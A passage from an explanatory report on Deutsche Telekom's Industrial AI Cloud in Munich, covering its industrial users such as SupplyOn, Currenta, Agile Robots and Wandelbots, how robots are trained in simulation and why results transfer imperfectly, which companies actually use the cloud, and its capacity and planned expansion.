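The time saving isn't defined either. Software can shorten planning, inspection or the search for a defect's cause, but it can't halve the time paint needs to dry. "30 percent more efficient planning" could mean that a plan takes 30 percent less time, or that planners complete 30 percent more plans in the same time, in which case each plan takes only 23 percent less time. Without definitions, a manufacturer can't use any of the three figures to estimate its own savings.

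### SupplyOn's purchasing agents

SupplyOn's AI agents do office work. Under the June 2026 agreement, the company's first product on the Munich cloud is AI-native Sourcing, which helps purchasing departments choose suppliers, evaluate bids and prepare decisions. T-Systems says all of the product's AI processing takes place in the Munich data centre. Agents for planning, quality assurance, electronic invoices and risk management are to follow.

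Comparing bids takes time because suppliers describe their offers in different ways. For example, a manufacturer that needs 50,000 brackets might receive one bid of €4.00 each plus €60,000 for tools, and another of €4.60 each plus €20,000 for tools. The first bid has the lower price per part but the higher total, at €260,000 compared with €250,000. An AI agent can find these numbers in long documents, put them in the same format and point out missing information, such as a delivery date. T-Systems describes the agents as support for purchasing teams, which suggests that employees still make the final choice.

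The product was apparently not yet in general use when T-Systems announced the agreement. T-Systems stated that SupplyOn "uses" the cloud for AI-native Sourcing, but described what the agents do for customers in the future tense and said the other agents would come "following the launch". In November, Bernhard did not mention SupplyOn among the site's users, but the list was incomplete, so the omission doesn't show whether the product has launched since.

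SupplyOn's existing network has 140,000 companies, which SupplyOn describes as suppliers. That is not the number of companies using AI, since a manufacturer could use an agent to compare suppliers' bids without the suppliers using AI.

The computing may also be small. Ten bids of 25,000 tokens each would total 250,000 tokens. At the standard price T-Systems publishes for its language models, processing them once would cost five cents, and ten times 50 cents. SupplyOn's terms may differ, but a purchasing assistant needs far less computing per task than a crash simulation.

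### Currenta's laboratory prototype

Currenta operates the Chempark, a group of sites in western Germany where many chemical companies share power, waste treatment and other services. Bernhard lists Currenta among the users of the Munich cloud. In October 2026 T-Systems announced that Currenta was using the cloud to develop a first prototype for laboratory automation.

Currenta is working with Wandelbots on the ELARA project, according to *From the Cloud to the Lab*, a report in the chemical trade press. The project concerns laboratory work with thousands of samples, where each step saved makes a difference. In *KI* ("AI"), an article in the newspaper Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, Kaeding calls ELARA a research project and says the laboratory is the environmental laboratory at the Leverkusen site.

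As with a factory twin, Currenta can test the automation in a virtual laboratory before it buys and installs robots. If a robot needed 90 seconds to handle a sample, for example, 1,000 samples would take 25 hours, so one robot could not finish them in a day. A simulation could also show whether two robots would get in each other's way or both wait for the same measuring instrument.

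## Training and programming robots

A conventional factory robot repeats positions that an engineer has programmed, so it works only if every part is in the right place. Its gripper may miss a part that is a centimetre to one side. Robotics companies deal with this in two ways. Some train a neural network to choose each movement from the robot's camera images and sensor readings. Others keep the programmed movements but test and adjust them in simulation, where collisions cause no damage. Of the robotics companies linked to the Munich cloud, Agile Robots takes the first approach and Wandelbots mainly the second.

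### Trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. To teach a robot arm to push a peg into a hole, for example, developers go through these steps:

1. They build a model of the arm, the peg and the hole. It includes the weight of each part, the strength of each motor and the delay before a motor responds.
2. The simulator creates thousands of copies of the scene and varies the friction, the weights, the lighting and the position of the peg from copy to copy.
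3. In each copy, the control network receives the sensor readings and chooses a movement. At first its choices are close to random.
4. The simulator calculates what happens, and a program awards points: a few for bringing the peg closer to the hole and many for pushing it in. When an attempt succeeds, fails or runs out of time, the simulator resets that copy and starts another attempt.
5. The training program changes the network's parameters so that movements followed by high scores become more likely.
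6. After many rounds, the developers load the network onto the real arm and count how often it succeeds.

The score usually gives less weight to points that come later:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the points after each movement, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a point earned 100 movements later counts as about 0.37 of a point, so a quick insertion scores higher than a slow one. The training program compares each score with the usual score from a similar position. If attempts from there usually score 40, the program makes the chosen movement more likely after a score of 55 and less likely after a score of 30.

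Conditions vary in step 2 because nobody knows exactly what they will be in the factory. A little oil, for instance, changes the friction between two steel parts. A network that works across a wide range of friction values will probably also work at the real one. Too wide a range can make the task impossible to learn at first, so *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on Nvidia's robot-training software of that name, includes a method that makes the conditions harder as the network improves.

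Simulation makes this amount of practice feasible. If 4,096 simulated robots run at real-time speed, they gather 4,096 hours of experience in one hour, enough for almost 1.5 million attempts at a ten-second task. One real arm would have to run day and night for about 171 days to match that, and someone would have to put the peg back after every attempt.

The simulation can also run much faster than real time. In a test reported in *Isaac Lab*, eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, as many as one RTX PRO Server holds, trained a robot to grasp and lift objects in 16,384 simulated scenes at once. They completed more than 900,000 steps a second, including the time needed to update the network. If the robot chose 50 movements a second, this would equal five hours of experience for every second of training. The test used no simulated cameras, which would have slowed it considerably.

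### Learning from people and artificial images

Some tasks are hard to award points for. A programmer can easily detect whether a peg is in a hole, but not whether a cable lies neatly. Developers can instead use imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot by remote control or with a virtual-reality headset while a computer records the camera images and the commands. The network then learns to predict the person's command from the image by reducing the average squared error, as in training a surrogate model.

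In imitation learning, small errors add up. If the robot drifts two centimetres off course, it may reach a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, and its next movement may be even worse. One remedy is to train two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by trial and error in a simulator, which gives it the exact position of every object, information a real factory can't supply. The student receives only camera images and learns to imitate the teacher. Whenever the student drifts off course, the teacher provides the correct movement from that position.

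Demonstrations take a person's time, so developers also multiply them in simulation. Isaac Lab can divide a recording into parts, such as reaching for a bolt and placing it in a hole. If the bolt lies 10 centimetres further left in a new scene, the software shifts the first part of the movement by 10 centimetres and joins it to the rest. One demonstration can produce thousands of variants this way, but they all use the same basic technique, so they won't teach the robot what to do if it drops the bolt.

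To train a network to find a bolt in a photograph, someone normally has to mark the bolt in thousands of pictures. A simulator can produce artificial images and mark the bolt automatically, because it already has the bolt's exact position. It can also change the colours, lighting and background. These images use a lot of memory. With the most realistic method in *Isaac Lab*, one RTX PRO 6000 ran out of memory when it simulated more than 48 cameras. A faster method draws all the camera views as tiles in one large picture, which allows several thousand cameras but makes the images slightly less realistic.

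### Robot foundation models and the servers they need

A robot foundation model is a neural network that developers train on data from many tasks, and often many kinds of robot, before they adapt it to a particular job. It is much larger than a network trained only to insert pegs, which can't also polish a door. Nvidia announced one such model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("Nvidia's summer, winter for robot-model companies?"; 易, 2026) lists its training data as about 403,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots. The human video, more than 90 percent of the total, contains no motor commands. But GR00T 2 learns to predict the next images as well as the robot's movements, so it can still learn from this video how objects behave when someone handles them.

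Adapting such a model takes little data. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 percent of attempts across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and in 95 percent after five. Docca also writes that it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once with no demonstration, but 易 puts its average success rate without demonstrations at 40 percent.

Nvidia (2024) recommends a different computer for each stage of robot development: DGX servers for training, RTX PRO Servers for simulation and generating synthetic data, and a small computer called Jetson Thor inside the robot.

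| Stage | Suitable computer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cameras and artificial images | RTX PRO | It has ray-tracing circuits |
| Trial and error with a small control network | RTX PRO | Simulation and training can share a GPU |
| Training a robot foundation model | DGX B200 | It has more memory and faster links between GPUs |
| Testing the model in a simulated factory | RTX PRO | The test needs camera images again |
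| Controlling the real robot | Computer in the robot | Movements can't wait for a distant data centre |

The division isn't strict. Nvidia's *RTX PRO Server* advertises the RTX PRO cards for training as well, and the Isaac Lab test ran both simulation and training on them. A company with a small control network could do all its work on one RTX PRO Server, while the developer of a foundation model would probably want both types.

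### Agile Robots' foundation model

Agile Robots, a Munich company founded in 2018 by experts from the German Aerospace Center, makes robot arms, mobile platforms, robotic hands and a humanoid. Carmakers and electronics companies use its robots for assembly and polishing. Agile Robots is developing a foundation model that it can adapt to each customer's tasks. The company says a robot can then learn a new task in hours instead of weeks. It gives no test results for this claim, but GR00T 2's results after five demonstrations make a few hours plausible for a simple task.

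Agile Robots collects real training data from industrial processes, including those in its own factories, where it makes nearly all its products. It also generates data in simulation and employs people to produce demonstrations in what it calls "data farms". The company considers the factory data its main advantage over competitors, since video of people at home contains little about how hard to press a polishing tool against a metal part. It hasn't published how many hours of data come from each source, so outsiders can't compare its data with Nvidia's.

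At the Automatica trade fair in Munich in June 2025, visitors could tell Agile Robots' two-armed H10-W robot in ordinary language to replace hard drives in a server. The robot drove to the rack, found the slots, pulled out the old drives and pushed in new ones. Agile Robots attributes the demonstration almost entirely to foundation models and says they needed no examples of the specific task. It doesn't report how often the robot succeeded. The demonstration came more than seven months before the Munich cloud opened, so it can't be a result of training there.

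Agile Robots plans to use the cloud to train the model, generate artificial data and, according to Hacker, test the model for whole fleets of robots. In November 2025 the company said that training would start in 2026. Agile Robots' *Agile ONE powers up Europe's largest AI factory* (2026), published the day the cloud opened, still described the training in the future tense. An undated article on the company's website describes the work in the present tense. None of these accounts gives the model's size, the number of GPUs or the gain in success rate, so they don't show how much work Agile Robots is doing in Munich or how well it works.

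The company's robots have also been used at the data centre for tasks unrelated to renting its GPUs. In November 2025 Schindera wrote that the H10-W would install server racks there and that Agile robots were helping to lay the fibre-optic cable. The robots did not need the unfinished cloud for this work. At a ceremony on 4 February 2026, the humanoid Agile ONE pressed the button that switched the cloud on.

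Agile ONE is meant to carry goods, pick up and place parts, and operate machines. It is 174 centimetres tall, weighs 69 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms, according to heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*. Separate layers of its AI plan tasks, react quickly and control fine movements. Force sensors in the joints and fingertips let it adjust its grip, and videos show it picking up screws. Heise online considered it an open question whether the robot could do more delicate assembly.

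Not every Agile robot depends on the model from Munich. In March 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that the company would also use Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's foundation models. Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026) reports that a smaller research humanoid, the Agile ONE SN, comes with Nvidia's GR00T 1.7. TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026) reports that the company plans to make 1,000 to 2,000 of this robot and its sister model in 2027. Universities can train these robots wherever they like, so sales won't show how much Agile Robots uses the Industrial AI Cloud. Neither will the 20,000 robotic systems the company had installed by November 2025.

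### Wandelbots NOVA

Robot makers use different programming languages and controllers. A program for a Kuka arm doesn't run on one from ABB, so a factory that changes supplier normally has to rewrite its programs. With NOVA, software from the Dresden company Wandelbots, an engineer writes one program, and NOVA translates the program's movements into commands for the robot in use. The engineer still has to check that the new arm is long and strong enough.

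ManufacturingTomorrow's *Automatica 2025* describes three parts of NOVA. NOVA OS controls the robots in real time, the Developer Portal is for writing and simulating programs, and NOVA Cloud manages robots and their digital twins across several factories. For simulation, NOVA connects to Nvidia's Isaac Sim, which is built on Omniverse. Engineers test a program on a virtual robot, check for collisions and shorten the movements, then run the same program on the real robot.

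Wandelbots' most detailed customer example is Volkswagen Sachsen, which tested the installation of roof liners at its Dresden factory. A roof liner is large and flexible, so it sags differently each time a robot lifts it. Nvidia reports that simulation cut the development time for new robotic assembly tasks from months to less than a day. But in the same account, Nvidia says that programming the robots by hand took several weeks, and elsewhere puts the gain at "from weeks to minutes". These figures probably refer to different parts of the work, such as writing a program and developing a complete robot station, but Nvidia doesn't specify which part would take less than a day. The Volkswagen system was not yet in serial production.

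Schaeffler's project with Wandelbots involves soft material too. According to *From Simulation to Scale*, the process once seemed impossible to automate, and the companies showed it running in Paris in June 2025. They claim faster installation, lower engineering costs and more parts made correctly at the first attempt, but again give no figures. Robotics 24/7's *Automatica 2025* also names SmartRay and SHL as users. Nvidia calls SmartRay a partner that uses NOVA for automated welding inspection.

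| Company | Use of NOVA | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Sachsen | Installing roof liners, in a test | Development in less than a day instead of months |
| Schaeffler | Handling soft material | No figures |
| SmartRay | Welding inspection | No figures |
| SHL | Not specified | No figures |

None of these accounts places the computing in Munich. Hacker wrote in November 2025 that NOVA "will run" on the Industrial AI Cloud, and Wandelbots' *Industrial AI Readiness* invites manufacturers to prepare for the cloud by connecting their machines and building digital twins. NOVA's basic functions would need little of the cloud's capacity. Translating a program takes hardly any computing, and the controller near the robot has to keep working if the connection fails. Detailed simulation and the training of control networks, however, would benefit from the GPUs.

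### Why success in simulation may not carry over

Small errors in a simulation rarely matter while a robot moves through empty space. If an arm is half a millimetre off course as it carries a box, nobody notices. Contact is different because a tiny change can decide between success and failure. When a peg presses against the sloping edge of a hole, it slides only if

tan(angle of the push) > friction coefficient

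where the angle is measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the peg slides at any angle above about 11 degrees. With 0.3, it needs almost 17 degrees. A push at 14 degrees would therefore slide the peg into the hole in a simulation that assumes 0.2, but jam it in a factory where the real value is 0.3.

Stiff parts also turn small position errors into large forces. If the arm and the parts together have a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre, an error of 0.1 millimetres presses the parts together with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The robot's hand may hide the hole from the camera at this moment, which makes the error harder to correct.

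*Play2Perfect* (2026) tested a robot hand trained in simulation. The hand had to pick up each part, turn it the right way and assemble it, with no further training on the real robot.

| Task on the real robot | Complete successes |
|---|---|
| Insertion, 10 mm clearance | 10 of 10 |
| Insertion, 2 mm clearance | 9 of 10 |
| Insertion, 0.5 mm clearance | 6 of 10 |
| Two-step beam assembly | 12 of 20 |
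| Inserting a leg and screwing it in | 5 of 10 |

The robot failed in 18 of the 60 attempts. It ran out of time in six, dropped the part in eight, and in four the camera system lost track of the part's position. Better contact physics alone would therefore not have prevented every failure. The robot also made only ten attempts per clearance, so the success rates are imprecise. With six successes out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent.

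Simpler tasks also show a gap between simulation and reality. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared several control networks on a small, inexpensive arm, and each had a success rate 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real arm. An earlier version of GR00T put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm easily pushed it away. Developers can correct a mistake like this by weighing the bin, but only after trying the task on a real robot and finding the cause.

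High scores in simulation can also hide differences between networks. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine networks for grasping blocks succeeded in 94.7 percent of simulated attempts on average, with little difference between them, but their results varied widely on the real robot. Success rates fell least for the networks that held the block in a more stable grip, probably because such a grip still works when the friction differs slightly from the simulation.

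The gap between simulation and reality also affects robots controlled by AI-written programs instead of a control network. *Agentic RSR* (2026) had an AI agent build a simulation of a real scene, write a program and improve it over repeated attempts. The agent solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and eight of those also worked on the real robot. The success rate of an older method, Code as Policies, fell from 50 percent in simulation to 26 percent on the real robot, so repeated practice in a simulation of the scene seems to produce programs that transfer better.

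Even an inaccurate simulation can help developers choose between networks. *Tacinf* (2026) lists four recent simulators whose scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.97 with results on real robots, where 1 is the maximum. But simulated and real success rates can differ even when the correlation is high. If three networks succeed in 60, 80 and 100 percent of simulated attempts and 30, 50 and 70 percent of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1, although every simulated score is 30 percentage points too high. A manufacturer could use such a simulator to pick the best network, but not to predict how many parts the robot would drop per day.

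### How developers narrow the gap

Varying the conditions during training is the most common remedy for differences between simulation and reality, and measuring the real robot is another. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, modelled the motor delays and force limits of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot before training it in Isaac Lab. The real Spot then ran at up to 5.2 metres a second, nearly three times its default limit, without further training. Inserting a peg into a hole also involves contact, but it requires far more precision than walking or running, where a foot can land a centimetre to one side without causing a fall.

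Force sensors help with assembly because they let the robot feel the edge of a hole that its camera can't see. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a network entirely in simulation on one task, pushing a six-sided peg into a hole. With force feedback, the network succeeded in 95 percent of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it hadn't trained on. Other networks trained with the same method handled clearances as small as 0.02 millimetres. *Play2Perfect* did much worse at 0.5 millimetres, but its robot had a harder task because it also had to pick up and turn the part with a many-jointed hand.

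Developers can also let the robot finish its training on the real machine. *SPARR* (2026) puts the usual success rate of assembly networks trained in simulation at up to 80 percent when they move to a real robot. It keeps the simulated network and trains a second one to correct it:

final movement = movement from the simulated network + correction learned on the real robot

The second network has much less to learn, because it only makes small changes to movements that are already nearly right. The aim is a success rate close to 100 percent. However, the factory has to set aside a real robot and real parts for the training.

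The newest version of Nvidia's Isaac Lab works with Newton, a physics program that can simulate flexible objects such as cables and cloth. Docca reports that, in one test with a robot hand, this combination trained up to 2.5 times faster than the older one. Simulating flexibility matters for jobs like Volkswagen's roof liners, where treating the part as a rigid board would give the wrong shape from the start.

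Finally, the robot can check its work and try again. If each attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time and a failed attempt does no damage, two attempts raise the success rate to 96 percent. 易 reports that GR00T 2, working with a second AI model that plans and checks each step, assembled three kinds of toys with success rates of 97 or 98 percent.

Factories need success rates at least this high. At 95 percent, a robot that tries to insert 1,000 parts a day leaves 50 for someone else to fix, and a product that needs ten such insertions would be assembled correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Faster simulation in Munich can give a robot more practice before it reaches the factory, but the manufacturer still has to test the real robot enough times to measure how often it fails.

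## Which companies use the cloud

More than 20 companies appear in announcements about the Industrial AI Cloud, but Deutsche Telekom and the press describe fewer than half of them as users. Confusion about who uses the cloud began in June 2025, when Nvidia's announcement of it also named BMW, Maserati, Mercedes-Benz, Schaeffler and Volvo Cars as companies that used Nvidia's technology. In November 2025, Deutsche Telekom presented "the first customers and users", three months before the cloud opened.

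The table below sorts the companies by the strength of the evidence that they use the cloud. Reported users are companies that T-Systems or the press has described since the opening as already working on the cloud. Announced partners have agreed to use the cloud or sell services on it, but there is no clear report that their work there has begun. Prospective users are companies that someone else has named as possible customers. Companies in the last group use Nvidia's technology, but no source links them to the Munich cloud.

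Some classifications depend on the sources' wording. EDAG counts as a user because T-Systems listed it among the companies already using the cloud in June 2026, two months after Deutsche Telekom wrote that it "will use" the cloud. SupplyOn counts as a partner because it was still connecting its platform in June. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom and Scheer Group Form Partnership in Process Automation* (2026) describes the plans of Scheer PAS, a German maker of office-process software, in the future tense. Volkswagen's entry in the table is based on WebWire's *Major Contract*, a June 2026 press release in which Abolhassan describes the cloud as an opportunity for the carmaker.

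| Status | Company | Country | Role | Intended work in Munich | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported user | Siemens | Germany | Manufacturer and software supplier | Engineering simulation | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
| Reported user | Daimler Truck | Germany | Truck maker | Tests of vehicle functions | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
| Reported user | Agile Robots | Germany | Robot maker | Robot foundation model | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
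| Reported user | Currenta | Germany | Operator of chemical sites | Laboratory automation | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
| Reported user | Wandelbots | Germany | Robot software company | Robot simulation and programming | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
| Reported user | PhysicsX | United Kingdom | Engineering software company | Surrogate models | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
| Reported user | Noxtua | Germany | Legal software company | Analysis of legal documents | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
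| Reported user | Soofi | Germany | Research project | Training a language model | Bernhard, Nov 2026 |
| Reported user | EDAG | Germany | Engineering company | Factory models and simulation | T-Systems, June 2026 |
| Reported user | Quantum Systems | Germany | Drone maker | AI for drones | T-Systems, June 2026 |
| Announced partner | SAP | Germany | Business software company | Platform for business data | Deutsche Telekom, Nov 2025 |
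| Announced partner | ServiceNow | United States | Business software company | Internal requests and approvals | T-Systems, June 2026 |
| Announced partner | SupplyOn | Germany | Supplier network | Purchasing agents | T-Systems, June 2026 |
| Announced partner | Scheer PAS | Germany | Process software company | Coordinating AI agents | Deutsche Telekom, 2026 |
| Announced partner | Perplexity | United States | AI search company | Chatbots | Deutsche Telekom, Nov 2025 |
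| Announced partner | EY | United Kingdom | Consultancy | Advice on AI strategy | Deutsche Telekom, Nov 2025 |
| Prospective user | BMW | Germany | Carmaker | Vehicle simulation | Deutsche Telekom, Nov 2025 |
| Prospective user | Mercedes-Benz | Germany | Carmaker | Vehicle simulation | Deutsche Telekom, Nov 2025 |
| Prospective user | Volkswagen | Germany | Carmaker | Not specified | WebWire, June 2026 |
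| Nvidia customer only | Maserati | Italy | Carmaker | None stated | Nvidia, June 2025 |
| Nvidia customer only | Schaeffler | Germany | Maker of bearings and vehicle parts | None stated | Nvidia, June 2025 |
| Nvidia customer only | Volvo Cars | Sweden | Carmaker | None stated | Nvidia, June 2025 |

Most of the evidence about who uses the cloud comes from the companies that run and sell it. *Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Artificial intelligence"), a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, cites Deutsche Telekom as the source for naming Siemens and Daimler Truck as users. Some users have confirmed their own work. PhysicsX says that it trains its models on the cloud, and Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association, who works on the Soofi language model, said at the opening that Soofi is trained there too. The evidence for Daimler Truck is Deutsche Telekom's statement and Abolhassan's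 example of faster tests. Neither Bernhard nor T-Systems says how many GPUs any user rents.

### BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen

BMW and Mercedes-Benz are on the list because of one sentence by Siemens chief executive Roland Busch. A Deutsche Telekom release quotes him as saying in November 2025 that Siemens customers like these two "can thus conduct highly complex simulations" on the cloud. The release quotes more than a dozen executives and politicians, but nobody from either carmaker.

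Neither company has confirmed using the cloud in later announcements by Deutsche Telekom and T-Systems or in press reports on the expansion. Both are also missing from the June and November 2026 user lists. Those lists are incomplete, and carmakers often keep development work secret, so they could still be customers. But Deutsche Telekom was advertising its best-known industrial users in November, and BMW, whose headquarters are a few kilometres from the Tucherpark, would have been an obvious name to include.

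BMW could also use the Munich GPUs without a contract with T-Systems. If a BMW engineer ran a simulation through a Siemens online service hosted on those GPUs, Siemens would be T-Systems' customer, and BMW might never be named as a user.

Volkswagen has a large contract with T-Systems, but for a different product from the Industrial AI Cloud. WebWire reports that T-Systems is using T Cloud Private to set up a private cloud for the Volkswagen Group and will operate it worldwide. It is meant to run applications for all the group's brands. New applications are already going there, and many existing ones are to follow in the long term.

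Hauke Stars, Volkswagen's board member for IT, said that T-Systems would operate the private cloud "at our locations", so its computing takes place at Volkswagen's sites, not in the Tucherpark. Abolhassan added that it gives Volkswagen "easy access" to the Munich GPUs, but the release doesn't mention any work for which Volkswagen has booked them.

Companies that work with PhysicsX or Wandelbots, such as Audi and SmartRay, are not necessarily users of the Munich cloud.

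### Few manufacturers, nearly all of them German

Of the ten reported users, only Siemens, Daimler Truck, Agile Robots and Quantum Systems are manufacturers. The others sell software or services, operate chemical sites or do research. Manufacturers may also use the cloud indirectly through some of them. For example, if PhysicsX trained surrogate models in Munich for five carmakers, the list would include PhysicsX but not the carmakers.

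In June 2025 Deutsche Telekom described the project as a cloud for European manufacturers, but no manufacturer from outside Germany is among the reported users. The only foreign company among them, PhysicsX, sells software. Maserati and Volvo Cars, the two foreign manufacturers in the table, have no stated link to Munich. T-Systems may be selling first to companies it already serves. Bernhard reports that Abolhassan said at the November press conference that finding enough customers was sales work and that Deutsche Telekom's strong business with corporate customers helped. Distance is unlikely to explain the lack of foreign manufacturers, since a few extra milliseconds make no difference to a simulation that runs for hours.

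Small and medium-sized manufacturers are missing too. Wandelbots and Noxtua are young technology companies, not the established family firms that Germans usually mean by the *Mittelstand*. EDAG makes the most concrete offer to such firms, with ready-made packages that include access to the Munich GPUs, so the manufacturer doesn't have to set up its own cluster. Deutsche Telekom named no buyer when it announced the packages in April.

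In November, Deutsche Telekom still described smaller manufacturers as customers it wanted to reach. Abolhassan said that the cloud has 40 models available, and that these companies need advice because building an industrial application with a foundation model "is not so easy". For a company with a few hundred employees, access to a model probably costs less than building the application. T-Systems' smallest plan for ready-trained models has a minimum spend of €12,000 a year, far less than the salary of a developer who could do that work.

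### Language models, legal work and defence

Soofi, a language model, is the largest non-manufacturing project with a known contract. Seven research institutions and two start-ups are developing it, and Leibniz Universität Hannover awarded Deutsche Telekom the contract for the computing, according to Kühn. Bienert said that the cloud had won an international tender.

A common estimate shows how much of the site such a project can occupy:

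operations for training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the training text

Assuming Soofi's training text had 10 trillion tokens and every token used all of the model's 100 billion parameters, the training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A SuperPod running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed would need about five months to do this. One research project could therefore occupy a twelfth of the site's B200s for about five months, or a third of them for more than five weeks. Test runs and failed attempts would require more computing time.

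Noxtua is building an AI system for lawyers that can analyse more than 60 million legal documents, according to T-Systems. At 5,000 tokens per document, the collection would have 300 billion tokens. A model the size of Soofi could process them once with about 1 percent of the operations in the training example. Noxtua's long-term use of the cloud will therefore depend mostly on how many lawyers use the system and how often Noxtua retrains its models.

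The evidence that Perplexity, an American AI search company, uses the cloud is weaker. In November 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the partnership would let Perplexity run inference in Germany. T-Systems describes Perplexity's role as providing AI chatbots. A popular chatbot could keep many GPUs busy all day, but Perplexity appears in neither the June nor the November list of users.

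Public-sector use is also mostly planned. Deutsche Telekom (2026) advertises automated citizen services and faster processes in hospital emergency departments, but none of the lists of users includes a public authority or a hospital. Soofi's contract, however, came from a public university, and security agencies might not allow T-Systems to name them.

The clearest link to defence is Quantum Systems, a German company that makes surveillance drones for armed forces. In November 2025 its co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, spoke only of what the cloud could do for Europe's security. By June 2026 T-Systems was describing the company as "developing and operating autonomous systems" with large amounts of data. Quantum Systems probably uses the Munich cloud mainly to train neural networks, for example to recognise vehicles from the air. A drone has to run the finished network on board because an enemy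 can jam its radio link.

The industrial share of the cloud's use is unknown, since Deutsche Telekom and T-Systems give no breakdown by sector in these announcements. Eight of the ten reported users do industrial work if we include Quantum Systems, but their share of the computing capacity could be very different. For example, if Soofi rented 1,000 GPUs and each of the others rented 100, the industrial users would account for only 42 percent of the rented GPUs. The categories also overlap, since Quantum Systems is both a manufacturer and a defence company, and Soofi's developers want industry to use their model.

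### From "over a third" to "sold out"

At the opening in February 2026, Kühn wrote that existing customers were using over a third of the cloud's capacity. In September, *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), a report on a financial news site, put the figure at more than 60 percent. In November, Abolhassan said the cloud was "sold out."

This pattern doesn't fit two earlier reports. TelecomTV's *DT CEO* quoted Tim Höttges, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, as saying in May that the Blackwell GPUs were "fully utilised" and reported that the company was thinking about doubling the site. TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* also reported that the Blackwell capacity had sold out. Unless a large customer left over the summer, these reports and the 60 percent figure for September must be based on different measures.

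The most likely explanation is that Höttges was speaking only of the B200s, as Abolhassan apparently was in November. The B200s make up an estimated 61 to 72 percent of the site's GPUs. If customers had rented all of them and hardly any RTX PRO cards, the whole site would be a little over 60 percent full, which matches the September figure. *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* doesn't define capacity, so this is an inference.

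The figures could also differ because customers may not always be running the GPUs they rent. If they had rented every GPU but ran each one for only 15 hours a day, the cloud would be sold out but 62.5 percent busy.

The February figure is also ambiguous, because Kühn doesn't say whether "capacity" meant the installed GPUs or the planned total, and the computer rooms were still far from complete. A third of the planned 10,000 GPUs is about 3,300, but if only 4,000 were installed, a third would be about 1,300.

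"Sold out" may not apply to every card. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that the first stage is fully utilised, but Abolhassan said at the same event that the RTX PRO cards were harder to sell. Both can be true if those cards sold more slowly but are now rented too. Some may still be available, so a manufacturer that needs them could still ask. Two reports from May and Abolhassan's remarks in November provide much stronger evidence of a shortage of B200s.

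### Why the other cards are harder to sell

Abolhassan said that the cards need more explaining. Part of the reason is the work they suit. A team that trains language models usually knows which GPUs it needs and already has the software. A manufacturer that wants a digital twin must first prepare its factory data and find a suitable application. T-Systems therefore has to sell the manufacturer a whole project before it can rent out the cards.

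The RTX PRO cards also face more competition from computers that manufacturers own. An engineering department can put one or two of the cards in a workstation, while very few companies have the power supply and cooling for a SuperPod.

EDAG's packages could help because they combine RTX PRO cards with software and advice. If the packages sell well, the cards could become an important part of the cloud's industrial use.

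### The €250 million expansion

On 1 June 2026 Höttges announced that Deutsche Telekom would double the number of Nvidia processors in Munich to 20,000, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. On 9 November the company said the expansion would cost just under €250 million and add B300 chips. Bernhard reports that Deutsche Telekom would not give the exact number of chips or a delivery date. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the site would later also use chips from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden.

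The expansion costs a quarter as much as the first stage, although Deutsche Telekom describes it as a doubling. Part of the difference is that the company has already gutted the building and installed the cooling. The two sums may also cover different things. If Nvidia again pays for the chips, as Weidenmüller said it did for the first stage, the €250 million may not include their full price.

Höttges said the expansion would fill the Tucherpark site and that a third step was already in planning. Abolhassan said the company had enough interested customers to fill six or seven more floors. This is a sales forecast, and those customers have not necessarily signed contracts. Höttges was more cautious about an EU gigafactory, where operators would have to reserve 60 percent of the capacity for public bodies. He expects that rule to leave expensive chips idle, and said the project's investors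 could not finance it on those terms.

Bernhard and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung write that the site's power supply will rise *to* 20 megawatts, but Schilling, in *NVIDIA B300*, writes that it will rise *by* 20 megawatts. heise online estimated the site's supply and cooling capacity before the expansion at 15 to 20 megawatts, and Data Center Map's *Polarise AI Hub MUC* lists it as a 15-megawatt facility. An increase of 20 megawatts would therefore bring it to at least 35 megawatts.

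"To 20 megawatts" is the better-supported reading. Two reports on the announcement agree on it, and it needs much less additional power and cooling in an underground building with little room left. But it is hard to reconcile with 10,000 more chips. If a B300 server draws as much as a DGX B200, the additional power at full load would be:

10,000 ÷ 8 × 14.3 kilowatts × 1.2 ≈ 21 megawatts

This is close to Schilling's figure. The numbers fit "to 20 megawatts" better if Deutsche Telekom is doubling only the B200-class chips. The first stage needs roughly 16 megawatts at full load, and about 6,100 B300s would add 13, for a total of 29. Servers rarely draw their maximum power, and at two thirds of the maximum the site would use a little under 20 megawatts. It would then have about 16,000 GPUs after the expansion, not the 20,000 that Höttges announced in June.

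## Keeping data in Europe: what was offered and what it covers

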